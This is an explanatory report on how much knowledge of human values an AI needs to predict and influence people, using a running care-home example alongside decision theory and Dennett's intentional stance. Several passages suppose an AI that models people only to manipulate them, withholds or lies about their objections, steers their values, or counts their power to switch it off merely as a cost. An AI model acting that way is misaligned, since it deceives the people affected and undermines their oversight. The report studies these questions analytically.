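# How much of human values an AI must learn in order to predict and steer people

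## What it would mean for an AI to know what people want

An AI that acts among people does better if it can predict them. A delivery robot has to guess whether a pedestrian will step aside, and a program that negotiates contracts has to guess which offer the other party will refuse. Neither needs to care about people to have an instrumental motive for learning about them, meaning a reason to learn or do something because it serves some other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will tend to value many kinds of information, because better information makes for better decisions. Developers also push AI systems to learn about people, because they train and select the systems for results, and so for whatever knowledge about people improves those results. In this report, capability pressure means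 that push from developers, and an AI's human model means whatever inside it produces its predictions about people.

How much goes into the human model is an open question. It might include little more than habits, such as when people shop and which headlines they click. It might also include what people want and what they would object to, or even what they would value after long thought, which most people could not say about themselves.

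People who argue about the dangers of AI often assume that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost any mental task, would know exactly what we want. Optimists find this comforting. They say that a machine that cannot tell making people happy from putting everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs is too stupid to be dangerous, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous will understand what we meant. Pessimists agree that the machine would understand, but say it would still pursue whatever goal its builders had in fact given it. Their slogan is that the genie knows but doesn't care. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which implies that an AI could know what people want without caring about it.

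The careful form of the pessimists' reply assumes less than the slogan suggests. It holds that a superintelligence's map of the world *can* include our true values, just as a good surveyor can map every footpath in Wales but may not have done so. This is a weaker claim than saying that the map already includes our values, and weaker still than saying that anyone else could read them there.

It also matters when an AI comes to understand human values. In the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), an early essay on how to give a machine human concepts, one writer granted that a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values makes little sense, but pointed out that an AI could be smart enough to program its own superior successor while still too dumb to understand them. Writing software and moral psychology take different skills, and an AI might have the first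 years before the second. That AI would then determine what its successor pursues before it understood what people value.

### Five things to know about one person

Suppose Marta, who is 52, has to decide what to do about her father. He is 84, lives alone two hours away, and left the gas on last month. An AI with access to her email, calendar and bank statements could know several quite different things about her.

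It could know what Marta will do. She will ring three care homes this week, visit two, put off the decision over Christmas, and sign with the one nearest her own house after his next fall. An AI might predict all of this correctly from the records of ten thousand families with similar incomes and distances, without knowing what Marta wants.

Her ordinary desires are what she wants now, as her choices, plans and requests show it. She wants her father safe. She wants to keep her job, and she wants her brother to pay his half. Knowing this helps most when circumstances change. If the nearest home closes, the records of other families may have little to offer, while an AI that knows what she is after can work out that she will look for another place within reach of her office. (Predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett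 named the intentional stance.)

A verdict is a person's actual approval of, or objection to, something presented to them. Suppose a nurse suggests putting cameras in the father's kitchen, and Marta's brother suggests telling him that the move is only for two weeks. Marta has no standing desire about either idea because neither had occurred to her. She will still approve of one and object to the other, and her own anger may surprise her.

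Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) uses a case similar to Marta's. An aged mother is trapped in a burning building. Her child, in a wheelchair outside, has a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome the user specifies more likely. It can't take instructions in English, so the child specifies a greater distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the child rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The child would have objected to both outcomes but hadn't thought to rule out either. Yudkowsky then asks whether the rescue would still be worth it if the family dog died fetching a fireman, if a convicted murderer died, or if every copy of a Bach fugue were lost. Most people have some answer to each question, but almost nobody had one ready beforehand.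 He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Marta's reflective judgement is what she concludes after thinking the matter over with more facts and arguments. Suppose she talks to her father's doctor, reads about how people with early dementia adjust to moving, and asks her father what he would like. By spring she may think that staying among his neighbours matters more than his safety, though in November she would have called that neglect. To predict this, an AI has to know which arguments she will encounter and how they affect her, including that she listens to the doctor more than to her brother.

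Marta's idealized values are what she would value after a specified ideal process, such as full information and unlimited careful thought. Nobody has been through such a process, and Marta won't go through one either. The best-known proposal of this kind for humanity as a whole is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

Having one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't guarantee having the others, even those that seem easier. Marta's oldest friend may be rightly sure that she will come to regret the care home, yet have no idea whether she will sign on Tuesday or Friday. The home's booking software may correctly predict that she will sign on Friday and get nothing else right.

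The way to check the AI's answer does change. Checking a prediction of behaviour only requires waiting to see what happens. Checking a verdict requires asking Marta about the proposal and allowing for politeness. Checking a reflective judgement requires giving her the facts and the six months, though her conclusion may depend on who supplied the facts. No future event would reveal idealized values, so someone would have to spell out the ideal process, and the answer might then depend on how they spelled it out.

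These distinctions would matter even if an AI were trying to give people what they want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". Such an AI might grant every wish anyone makes, until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might satisfy everyone's apparent preferences, including spite and vengeance that people might have outgrown. It might hold humanity permanently to the values of the 2020s, or let those values develop but steer them in a direction of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as ways of caring about people wrongly, but the examples also show how many things "what people want" can mean. The AI that grants wishes acts on people's requests, while the one that freezes the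 values of the 2020s may know people's present judgments very well but doesn't allow for what they would have concluded later.

### Three ways of having the knowledge

"Know" is as loose a word as "want". In the fullest everyday sense, an AI knows something when the information is stored in its model of humans and affects its predictions and plans. Marta's AI assistant knows about her objection in this sense if it avoids proposing the two-week lie because it expects her to refuse.

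Knowledge can also be computable on demand, meaning that the AI hasn't worked out the answer but has the data and ability to do so if it had a reason to try. People know most of their own verdicts in this way. Yudkowsky notes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that no brain has a prerecorded statement that blowing up a burning building with one's mother inside is a bad idea. A person looks ahead, sees that she would die, and drops the plan. Storing such judgements in advance would take a table with an entry for every possible course of events. Marta herself had no stored view on kitchen cameras the day before the nurse brought them up, so an AI with no record of her view is no worse off than she was then.

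But an AI will leave much of what it could compute uncomputed. Yudkowsky gave a deliberately silly example in the comments under *Magical Categories*. Anyone can easily turn the letters of a sentence into their numerical computer codes, add up the numbers, factorize the total and check whether it has two square factors. Nobody bothers, because the result doesn't matter to them. A superintelligence might likewise be able to compute Marta's idealized values but have no reason to do so. It could also compute them only if it had the facts about Marta that the computation takes as inputs and a definite procedure to run on them.

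Another kind of knowledge is the kind outsiders can read, meaning that people can get the information out of the AI and have grounds to trust it. An AI could have a complete account of Marta's objections and still withhold it or lie about it. An AI that stores few answers but works them out honestly when asked can tell people a lot, at least on the questions they think to ask.

The sentence "a superintelligence would know exactly what we want" could express any of fifteen claims, because there are five things the AI might know and three ways it might know each of them. The pessimists' slogan requires only a modest claim, that the AI could foresee our protests. The optimists' plan, to tell the AI to find out what we mean and do that, requires more. Its designers have to direct the AI at one particular thing among the five. They would also want a way to check that it had found the right one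 before it became too powerful to correct.

### Arguments at cross purposes

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in an exchange with Yudkowsky under *Magical Categories* that a machine would learn people's moral views whether it wanted to help humanity or wipe it out. People express or imply these views all day long, he wrote, in soap operas, in political debates, and on the phone to a friend after a break-up. Without a grasp of them, a lot of human behaviour makes no sense. He limited this argument to human morality as it currently is.

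Yudkowsky agreed with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. He expected a hostile AI to model people's moral reasoning accurately, but denied that it would go on to work out what those people would approve of after long reflection, or if they knew the true facts. A manipulator needs to know what its targets will believe and do, and they will have neither the facts nor the time to reflect. He allowed that the step from a predictive model of human reasoning to an idealized one might be short, but thought the AI would have no motive to take it. Legg suspected that the AI would take it anyway, by reading everything people had written on the subject and filling in the gaps, though he called his reasons for thinking so intuitive. In the terms used above, both men expected the AI to store and use verdicts, and both thought it might well be able to compute idealized values, but they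 disagreed about whether it would ever do so.

The dispute resumed in 2023 over GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Critics of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that it mostly did what users meant even when they worded the request badly. They did not claim that it cared about human values. Writers at MIRI had long treated it as hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes the way people do, and the critics argued that anyone could now get such rankings by asking GPT-4.

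Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* calling it obviously false that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the complexity of values mattered because an AI would have to be made to *want* something complicated. Others on his side added that a machine that gives sensible moral answers is no great advance on a telephone, since one can also dial a random number and ask whoever picks up. The critics thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context, while a language model can be part of the system whose plans it is judging.

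Both sides were probably right on the narrow points, because what a superintelligence could predict is a separate question from what a 2023 chatbot would tell its users. The critics did point to something new, since AI systems had readable knowledge of ordinary verdicts well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not seen GPT-4 coming.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about what "human values" means. On one definition, human values are what people say when asked what matters to them and what they would do in particular situations. On the other, they are what people would value after ideal deliberation, which would include considerations nobody has thought of yet. GPT-4 could report values in the first sense, as could most people. Working out values in the second sense would take original moral thinking, which may be about as hard as original science.

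Yudkowsky's essays support both readings. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* he writes of a finite description that would cover "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like a set of verdicts already implicit in a living brain. In *Magical Categories* he treats "good" as a category with borderline cases that people have not yet imagined and would have to argue out. He gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. An AI that had learned to tell the living from the dead using cases from ancient Greece could not use them to settle hers, because no ancient Greek lay breathing on life support with most of the brain gone. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes both readings, saying that an AI might aim for what people now pursue or for what they would pursue with more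 wisdom and knowledge.

People who use the asked-for sense will see GPT-4 as a large step towards a machine that knows human values. In the ideal sense, it is hard to say whether GPT-4 was a step at all, because researchers can compare a model's answers with people's actual replies, but nobody has the replies people would give after ideal deliberation.

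## How much an agent gains from a more accurate model of people

An AI has a reason to learn a fact about people only if knowing it could change what the AI does. Decision theorists measure that reason by the value of information, which is the payoff an agent can expect if it learns the fact and acts on it, minus the payoff it can expect from its best act without the fact. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits the definition to the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who published it in 1966.

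### What a verdict is worth

Suppose an AI manages a group of care homes and has to choose between two plans for next year. The cautious plan changes nothing and is worth 7 to the AI. The bold plan puts cameras in every resident's kitchen and lays off some of the night staff. It is worth 10 if the families accept it and 0 if they object, and the AI thinks the two responses are equally likely.

If the AI must choose without knowing the families' verdict, it takes the cautious plan, which is worth 7, over the bold plan, which is worth 5 on average. If it can learn the verdict first, it will choose the bold plan when the families accept and the cautious plan when they object, which averages 8.5. Knowing the verdict is therefore worth 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. Knowing their reasons as well adds nothing, because the AI will choose the cautious plan whether families dislike the cameras or the loss of night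 staff.

The reasons are worthless only because the AI has just two plans to choose from. Suppose it could also cut the night staff without installing cameras, which yields 9, or 0 if the families object to the staff cuts. Suppose too that half of all objections are about the cameras alone. An AI that knows only that the families object to the bold plan still does best with the plan that yields 7, since the revised plan would average 4.5. If it also knows why they object, it can get 9 half the time and 7 the other half, which averages 8. Its overall expected payoff rises from 8.5 to 9, so knowing the reasons adds 0.5 to the value of knowing the verdict.

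A better forecast doesn't always help, either, and a model of people may have to improve a good deal before the AI gains anything from the improvement. Suppose the AI is choosing between the two original plans and can only guess the verdict. Guesses that are right 70% of the time add nothing to its average result, because even when it expects acceptance, the bold plan averages only 7, which is no better than the other plan. Guesses that are right 80% of the time add 0.5, and at 90% they add 1.

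The same calculation applies when people may change their minds on reflection. Suppose the families are sure to accept the bold plan at first, but have a 40% chance of turning against it after thinking it over, which would make it worth 0. The bold plan is then worth 6 on average, so an AI that can't foresee a reversal chooses the alternative, which is worth 7. An AI that can foresee it gets 10 in the 60% of cases where the families stay content and 7 in the rest, or 8.8 on average. Foresight is therefore worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8. If the chance of a reversal were 5%, the AI would choose the bold plan even without foresight, and foresight would add only 0.35.

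The timing of the reversal matters as much as its likelihood. Suppose the bold plan yields its 10 in yearly instalments of 1, which stop when the families turn against it. If they would turn only after eight years, the AI gets at least 8 whatever happens, so a forecast of the reversal is of no use to it. If they would turn after three years, the forecast is worth 1.6. So an AI gains from modelling reflection only when the reflection will happen, and happen early enough to affect the payoff.

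Under the usual assumptions, free information can never lower an agent's expected payoff. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. An informed agent can pick the best act for each possible finding, while an uninformed agent has to pick one act for all of them. Averaged over the findings, the informed agent's payoff is therefore at least as high, and it is higher only if some finding would change the agent's choice.

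One of the assumptions is that finding something out doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Asking people questions often changes the facts too. Marta's brother wants to tell their father that the move is only for two weeks, but he can hardly ask him beforehand whether he would mind being lied to, because the question would reveal the lie. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* uses game theory to extend the classical definition to cases where rivals react to the inquiry. An AI with a good model of people can predict their answers without alerting them, which it can't do with a questionnaire.

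### What an agent has to know to cope with change

These calculations give the value of knowing one fact for one choice. A capable AI makes many choices under changing conditions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what it must know to keep choosing well. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility, or payoff. The others describe the environment, and each has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it.

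For example, the booking software at the home nearest Marta's house decides each week whether to hold a room for her. It gains 1 if it holds the room and she signs, loses 1 if it holds the room and she doesn't, and gets 0 if it lets the room go. Her father's falls affect how worried she is, and both her worry and her brother's willingness to pay affect whether she signs. All of these are upstream of the software's utility, meaning that they affect it directly or indirectly. How she will feel about the decision in five years isn't upstream, because the utility will already be settled by then.

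Richens and Everitt then change the environment through local interventions, each of which alters one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, the brother might refuse to pay, regardless of what he would otherwise have done, or the father might have one more fall than he would have had. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but can't practise under it. Its regret is how much less expected utility it gets than the best possible policy would.

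Their first theorem shows that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, one can reconstruct the whole causal model upstream of the utility from its decisions alone, including the arrows, the probabilities, and variables the agent never observes. They prove it by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose that with probability q something makes Marta sign regardless, and that otherwise her brother refuses to pay and nothing else is changed. As q rises from zero, ideal booking software will switch from letting the room go to holding it when her overall chance of signing reaches 50%. If the switch comes at q = 37.5%, her chance of signing after her brother refuses must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. With enough of these switching points, one can work out the rest of the model.

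*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that an agent must account for the direct causes of its payoff, the causes of those causes, and so on, if it is to control the payoff under every disturbance.

The theorem holds for "almost all" diagrams. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which an upstream variable makes no difference to the expected payoff. For example, if some fact about Marta made her more erratic without changing what she does on average, software whose payoff depended only on her average behavior could leave that fact out of its model.

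No real agent is perfect, so the second theorem allows some regret. The recoverable model is then approximate. For small regret, its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

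On this account, the families' reasons matter to an AI that has to predict the verdict after the cameras break, the fees go up or a newspaper runs a story, because it needs to know what produces the verdict. The reasons didn't help an AI that already knew the verdict and had only two plans to choose from.

The theorems have two important limits when applied to people. First, they require robustness to every mixture of changes to every variable in the diagram, which is far more than people normally require of booking software. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned less. Second, the theorems take the list of variables as given. If "what Marta wants" is one of the variables, a fully robust agent has to know how it works, but the theorems don't show that wants belong on the list.

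The proofs also cover only decisions that don't change the environment. Marta never hears whether the software has held a room, so the decision can't affect her. In most dealings with people, an agent's decisions do affect them. In one of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the posts a system shows a user change the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose choice of lane alters how other drivers behave. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved that robust agents must learn the causal model in cases like these too.

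### Goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. On any goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ.

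An agent's choices are provably enough to reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). The method is to have the agent choose between two goals. Suppose Marta is undecided, and the AI's action is to send her a brochure, after which she either rings the home or doesn't. One goal could be to bring about a hundred such occasions and have her ring at most 30 times. The other is to have her ring more than 30 times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the AI's first move shows which one it has chosen. If it chooses the likelier goal, it reveals something about how she responds to brochures. Varying the number 30 shows where its choice switches, and therefore roughly what probability it assigns to her ringing.

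Longer goals require more exact knowledge. For an event with a probability of one half, and an agent that stays within 10% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices put no useful bound on any transition probability. An AI that only wants Marta to ring today needs to know which message is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

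Even an agent that plans far ahead can miss unusual reactions. If the families have a 0.01 chance of revolting, the formula allows an error of about 0.015 at depth 101. That is larger than the chance of a revolt, so an AI could be very good at hundred-step plans and still treat a revolt as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the reconstructed model still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. The theorem's result therefore seems to extend to agents that are only good on average, at least in a small artificial world.

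The larger gap between these agents and an AI among people is that nobody can observe Marta's state of mind. Two later papers deal with hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see their surroundings imperfectly and act partly at random. This version still assumes that the goals are about the hidden states themselves. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals are only about what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An AI has to know about Marta's peace of mind if its goal is that she *be* at peace with her decision, but it may not have to if its goal is that she tick "satisfied" on a form.

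Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, two families may look alike today, but if the home misled one of them last year, an AI that often has to predict whom they will trust must remember which one it was. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. His results also don't extend to counterfactuals, and an AI can plan very well without knowing them. Marta, for instance, heard the doctor first and chose the home. Even a perfect model of what each action would bring about doesn't generally determine what she would have chosen had she heard her father first.

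### Which facts about Marta lie upstream

How much an AI needs to know about people depends on its goal. If the goal requires anything of people, what they do affects how well the AI does. Their ordinary desires matter less directly, because they shape what people do, and an AI that sells one standard product can manage without knowing them until conditions change.

Verdicts are upstream when people will learn of a plan and can do something about it, such as refusing to sign, complaining or switching the AI off. If Marta objects but has no way to act on her objection, it makes no difference to an AI that cares only about the fees. Reflective judgement comes in with a longer horizon. A salesman who is paid on signature can ignore what Marta will think in spring, but a home that relies on her fees for five years and on her good word to other families can't. What it needs to foresee is the reflection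 she will actually do, with whatever facts reach her and whatever mistakes she makes. (How well anyone can forecast that is a question for later.)

Idealized values are different because the ideal reflection that would produce them never takes place, so its outcome can't cause anything. However far ahead an agent plans, these values won't affect whether it achieves an ordinary goal. They become relevant if the goal is defined in terms of them, as it would be for an AI built to do what people would want under ideal reflection.

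Marta's idealized values and her behaviour both come from her character, but knowing those values would add little or nothing to an AI's predictions of what she will do. Everitt and colleagues give a test for this sort of claim. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades, and an applicant's race affects which school they attend, which affects their grades. By their test, once the university knows the school, also knowing the applicant's race adds nothing. Marta's case is similar, because an AI would have to work out her idealized values from evidence about her character, and it could use the same evidence to predict her behaviour directly. Few people reflect long and carefully enough about care homes to come close to their idealized values, but if Marta were going to, working out those values might still be a useful shortcut.

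### When the agent can't tell which facts will matter

The argument so far assumes that the AI knows its goal. An AI with a single goal needs little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much one learns about an unknown environment from being told the best policy for one fixed reward. If every possible environment with n states and m actions is equally likely beforehand, the policy provides exactly n log m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas fully describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

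The more varied an agent's goals are, the more accurate its model of people needs to be. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as equally good if they lead to the same updates when an agent uses them to plan. As the range of policies and value functions widens, fewer models are good enough, until only the true one is left. A general-purpose assistant may have to help with a divorce one day and a wage negotiation the next, and it can't predict which facts about people will matter after that. It therefore has some reason to learn facts that no present task requires.

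Learning a rarely useful fact about people can be well worth the effort for an AI that makes many decisions. Suppose the fact matters in one decision out of a thousand and is worth 1.5 units when it does, and learning it takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. An AI that makes a hundred decisions can expect to gain 0.15 units from the fact and should not learn it, while an AI that makes a million can expect to gain 1,500. The agent also doesn't need to train on every possible goal. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small set of simple goals for each transition. An agent needs a model of its environment to be competent at these goals, and it could then use that model for any other goal in the same environment. An AI may therefore learn things about people that none of its training tasks was about.

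I think this is a good argument for broad knowledge of people, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has to be complete. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proved that an agent able to carry out a given set of intentions must have a *partial* model of the world. In the paper's tabletop robot tasks, planning with a model restricted to the relevant actions earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, partly because there was less to search. People are generalists too, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes them as managing with incomplete and approximate causal models.

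A general agent can also put off learning a fact until it matters, though this works better for some facts than for others. An AI that deals with millions of people benefits from learning early how people react to finding out that someone has lied to them, because this will come up often. It can wait to learn one person's opinion of kitchen cameras until someone proposes installing them, provided that it will then have time to find out and that telling her why it is asking won't interfere with its goals.

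## Predicting people by attributing desires to them

Richens and Everitt's theorems show that a robust agent must know how desires work only if desires are among the variables in its situation. An AI might leave them out, since it could in principle predict Marta from the chemistry of her brain or from the habits of ten thousand similar families. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for decades that treating people as having beliefs and desires predicts more with less work than any other known method. If he was right, an AI with limited computing power has an instrumental reason to attribute desires to people, whatever its own goal.

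### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the *physical stance* and calculate the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. The player could take the *design stance* and follow the program's instructions, assuming that no part breaks down. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to do this. The remaining option was the *intentional stance*, in which the player assumes that the machine wants to win and has information about the position, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it.

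The easier methods are also riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because the predictions came true often enough to be useful. He didn't think it mattered here whether the computer really had beliefs, since anyone who prefers to speak of its "information" will make the same predictions.

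*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the method in steps. The first is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The second is to work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The last is to predict that it will do whatever furthers its desires in light of its beliefs.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to a person every truth that bears on their interests and that their experience has allowed them to learn. Marta knows what the nearest home charges because she asked, but she doesn't know how many of its residents wear glasses because, although she could have counted, it doesn't matter to her. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. If Marta wrongly thinks that her brother can't afford his half, it may be because she knows that he told her so and that he is usually honest.

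The predictor first assumes that the person has the standard desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. It then adds desires for whatever the person believes is good for them, and for whatever they believe is the best means to something they already want. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do.

People's words reveal much more specific desires than their behaviour does. Nobody could tell from a man's behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. But words can make a desire look more exact than it is. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies, "How many?" If the care home's form has a box for the moving date, Marta will write 14 January, though any day that month would have suited her. She may then start to insist on that date. An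 AI that took the form literally would be wrong about what she wanted before she filled it in.

The resulting predictions are usually coarse. Someone using this method can't work out exactly which shares a trader will buy, but may be confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the method rules out most moves even when it can't predict the exact one. Coarse predictions are often enough. For example, the home's booking software has to predict whether Marta will sign, but not the exact words she'll say as she does it.

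### The Martian and the Earthling

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict what happens on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without attributing beliefs and desires to anyone. Perhaps, then, we only appear to have beliefs and desires to observers of limited intelligence.

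Dennett answered with a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They hear Mrs Gardner ask her husband on the telephone whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then tell him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away, which keeps it from hitting another vehicle. The Earthling's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling knows nothing about the intersection.

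When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martian can predict how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that a Martian that doesn't see this has missed something real that all these movements have in common.

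Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw. A Martian that competes against an Earthling is already treating that Earthling as having beliefs and a wish to win. He took this to suggest that any being that communicates and makes predictions must at least think of itself and its fellows in these terms. That may be true, but it doesn't give the Martian a reason to think of Mr Gardner that way, because the Martian can already use physics to predict what he will do.

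The Martian's predictions are always at least as accurate as the Earthling's, so attributing desires adds no accuracy for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Dennett's argument gives an AI a reason to attribute desires only because its computing power is limited, as any real AI's is. Attributing desires probably saves even more computation when the aim is to influence people. A Martian that wanted Mr Gardner to buy red wine might have to simulate one intervention after another until it found one that worked, whereas an Earthling would just mention that the boss prefers red.

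### What a shorter description saves

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains these savings with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of black bars, a one-line rule can reproduce it. If random noise has changed some of the dots, one can give the rule and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.

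The saving shrinks as the noise grows. With the most efficient coding, the list of exceptions takes about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, as many as the full picture, and the pattern is gone. But someone who only needs the gist can leave out the list and describe the picture as bars with 25% noise. A person who predicts others from their desires similarly accepts some errors in exchange for a very short description.

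Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule, to illustrate how much calculation attributing desires can avoid. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. Mathematicians have shown that such cells can form a working computer, and one estimate for a self-reproducing version is about ten trillion cells. If the computer plays chess, an observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The second method may fail if the program plays badly, but a person can do it in their head.

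Attributing desires to Marta also greatly reduces how much an AI must learn to predict her. Suppose care homes differ in ten ways, such as near or far and cheap or expensive. That makes 1,024 possible homes and 523,776 pairs she might have to choose between. Instead of trying to record her choice for every pair, an AI could estimate ten numbers, one for how much she cares about each feature, and use them to predict her choice for any pair, including pairs nobody has offered her. If the ten numbers only roughly fit her choices, some predictions will be wrong.

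How much error to accept depends on the consequences of being wrong. Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong less often but works much harder on each bet. Jones may still get just as rich, because he can place more bets. An AI with plenty of computing power and a lot at stake can take Brown's approach.

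This limits what the argument can prove about a very capable AI, which could afford longer descriptions and might find better ones that don't mention desires. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find such a description. Dennett allowed that it might, but he was willing to bet against it, since a description not much shorter than the neural equivalent of the dot-by-dot one would cost too much to use. The argument therefore gives an AI reason to look for some compact description of what people are after, but doesn't guarantee that this description will match our own concepts. (The natural abstraction argument, which a later section discusses, is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.)

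Two descriptions of a person's desires can both predict her well and still disagree about what she will do. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she won't. If she does, Jones may dismiss his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought that both views could predict equally well over the long run, with no deeper fact making either one correct. But an AI running a crisis line needs to predict suicide, so Jones's view would be of little use to it even if it predicted Ella's everyday choices well.

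### Whether the method needs idealized values

By the desires Marta "ought" to have, Dennett means those one would expect of a creature with human needs in her position, so a predictor doesn't have to know what is really worth wanting. Similarly, in *Intentional Systems* a rational choice is the best one given certain goals, constraints and information, and the information may be false.

He does start from a perfectly rational agent, one who believes everything that follows from her beliefs. But the predictor then lowers this standard as the evidence requires, and Marta only has to be rational enough to draw the conclusions that bear on what she is about to do. Working out her idealized values instead means idealizing her further, by adding facts she doesn't have and arguments she has never heard. An AI that predicted her behaviour from those values would often be wrong. For example, full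 information might convince her that her father is better off at home, but she signs because she doesn't have that information.

The method yields ordinary desires and doesn't require idealized values. An AI can work out many verdicts from people's ordinary desires. Dennett asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college create and grant degrees whenever it liked. Few people have considered this, but most can quickly see what the colleges would do and why others would object. Similarly, an AI that knows Marta wants her father to trust her can expect her to reject her brother's two-week lie if their father is likely to find out.

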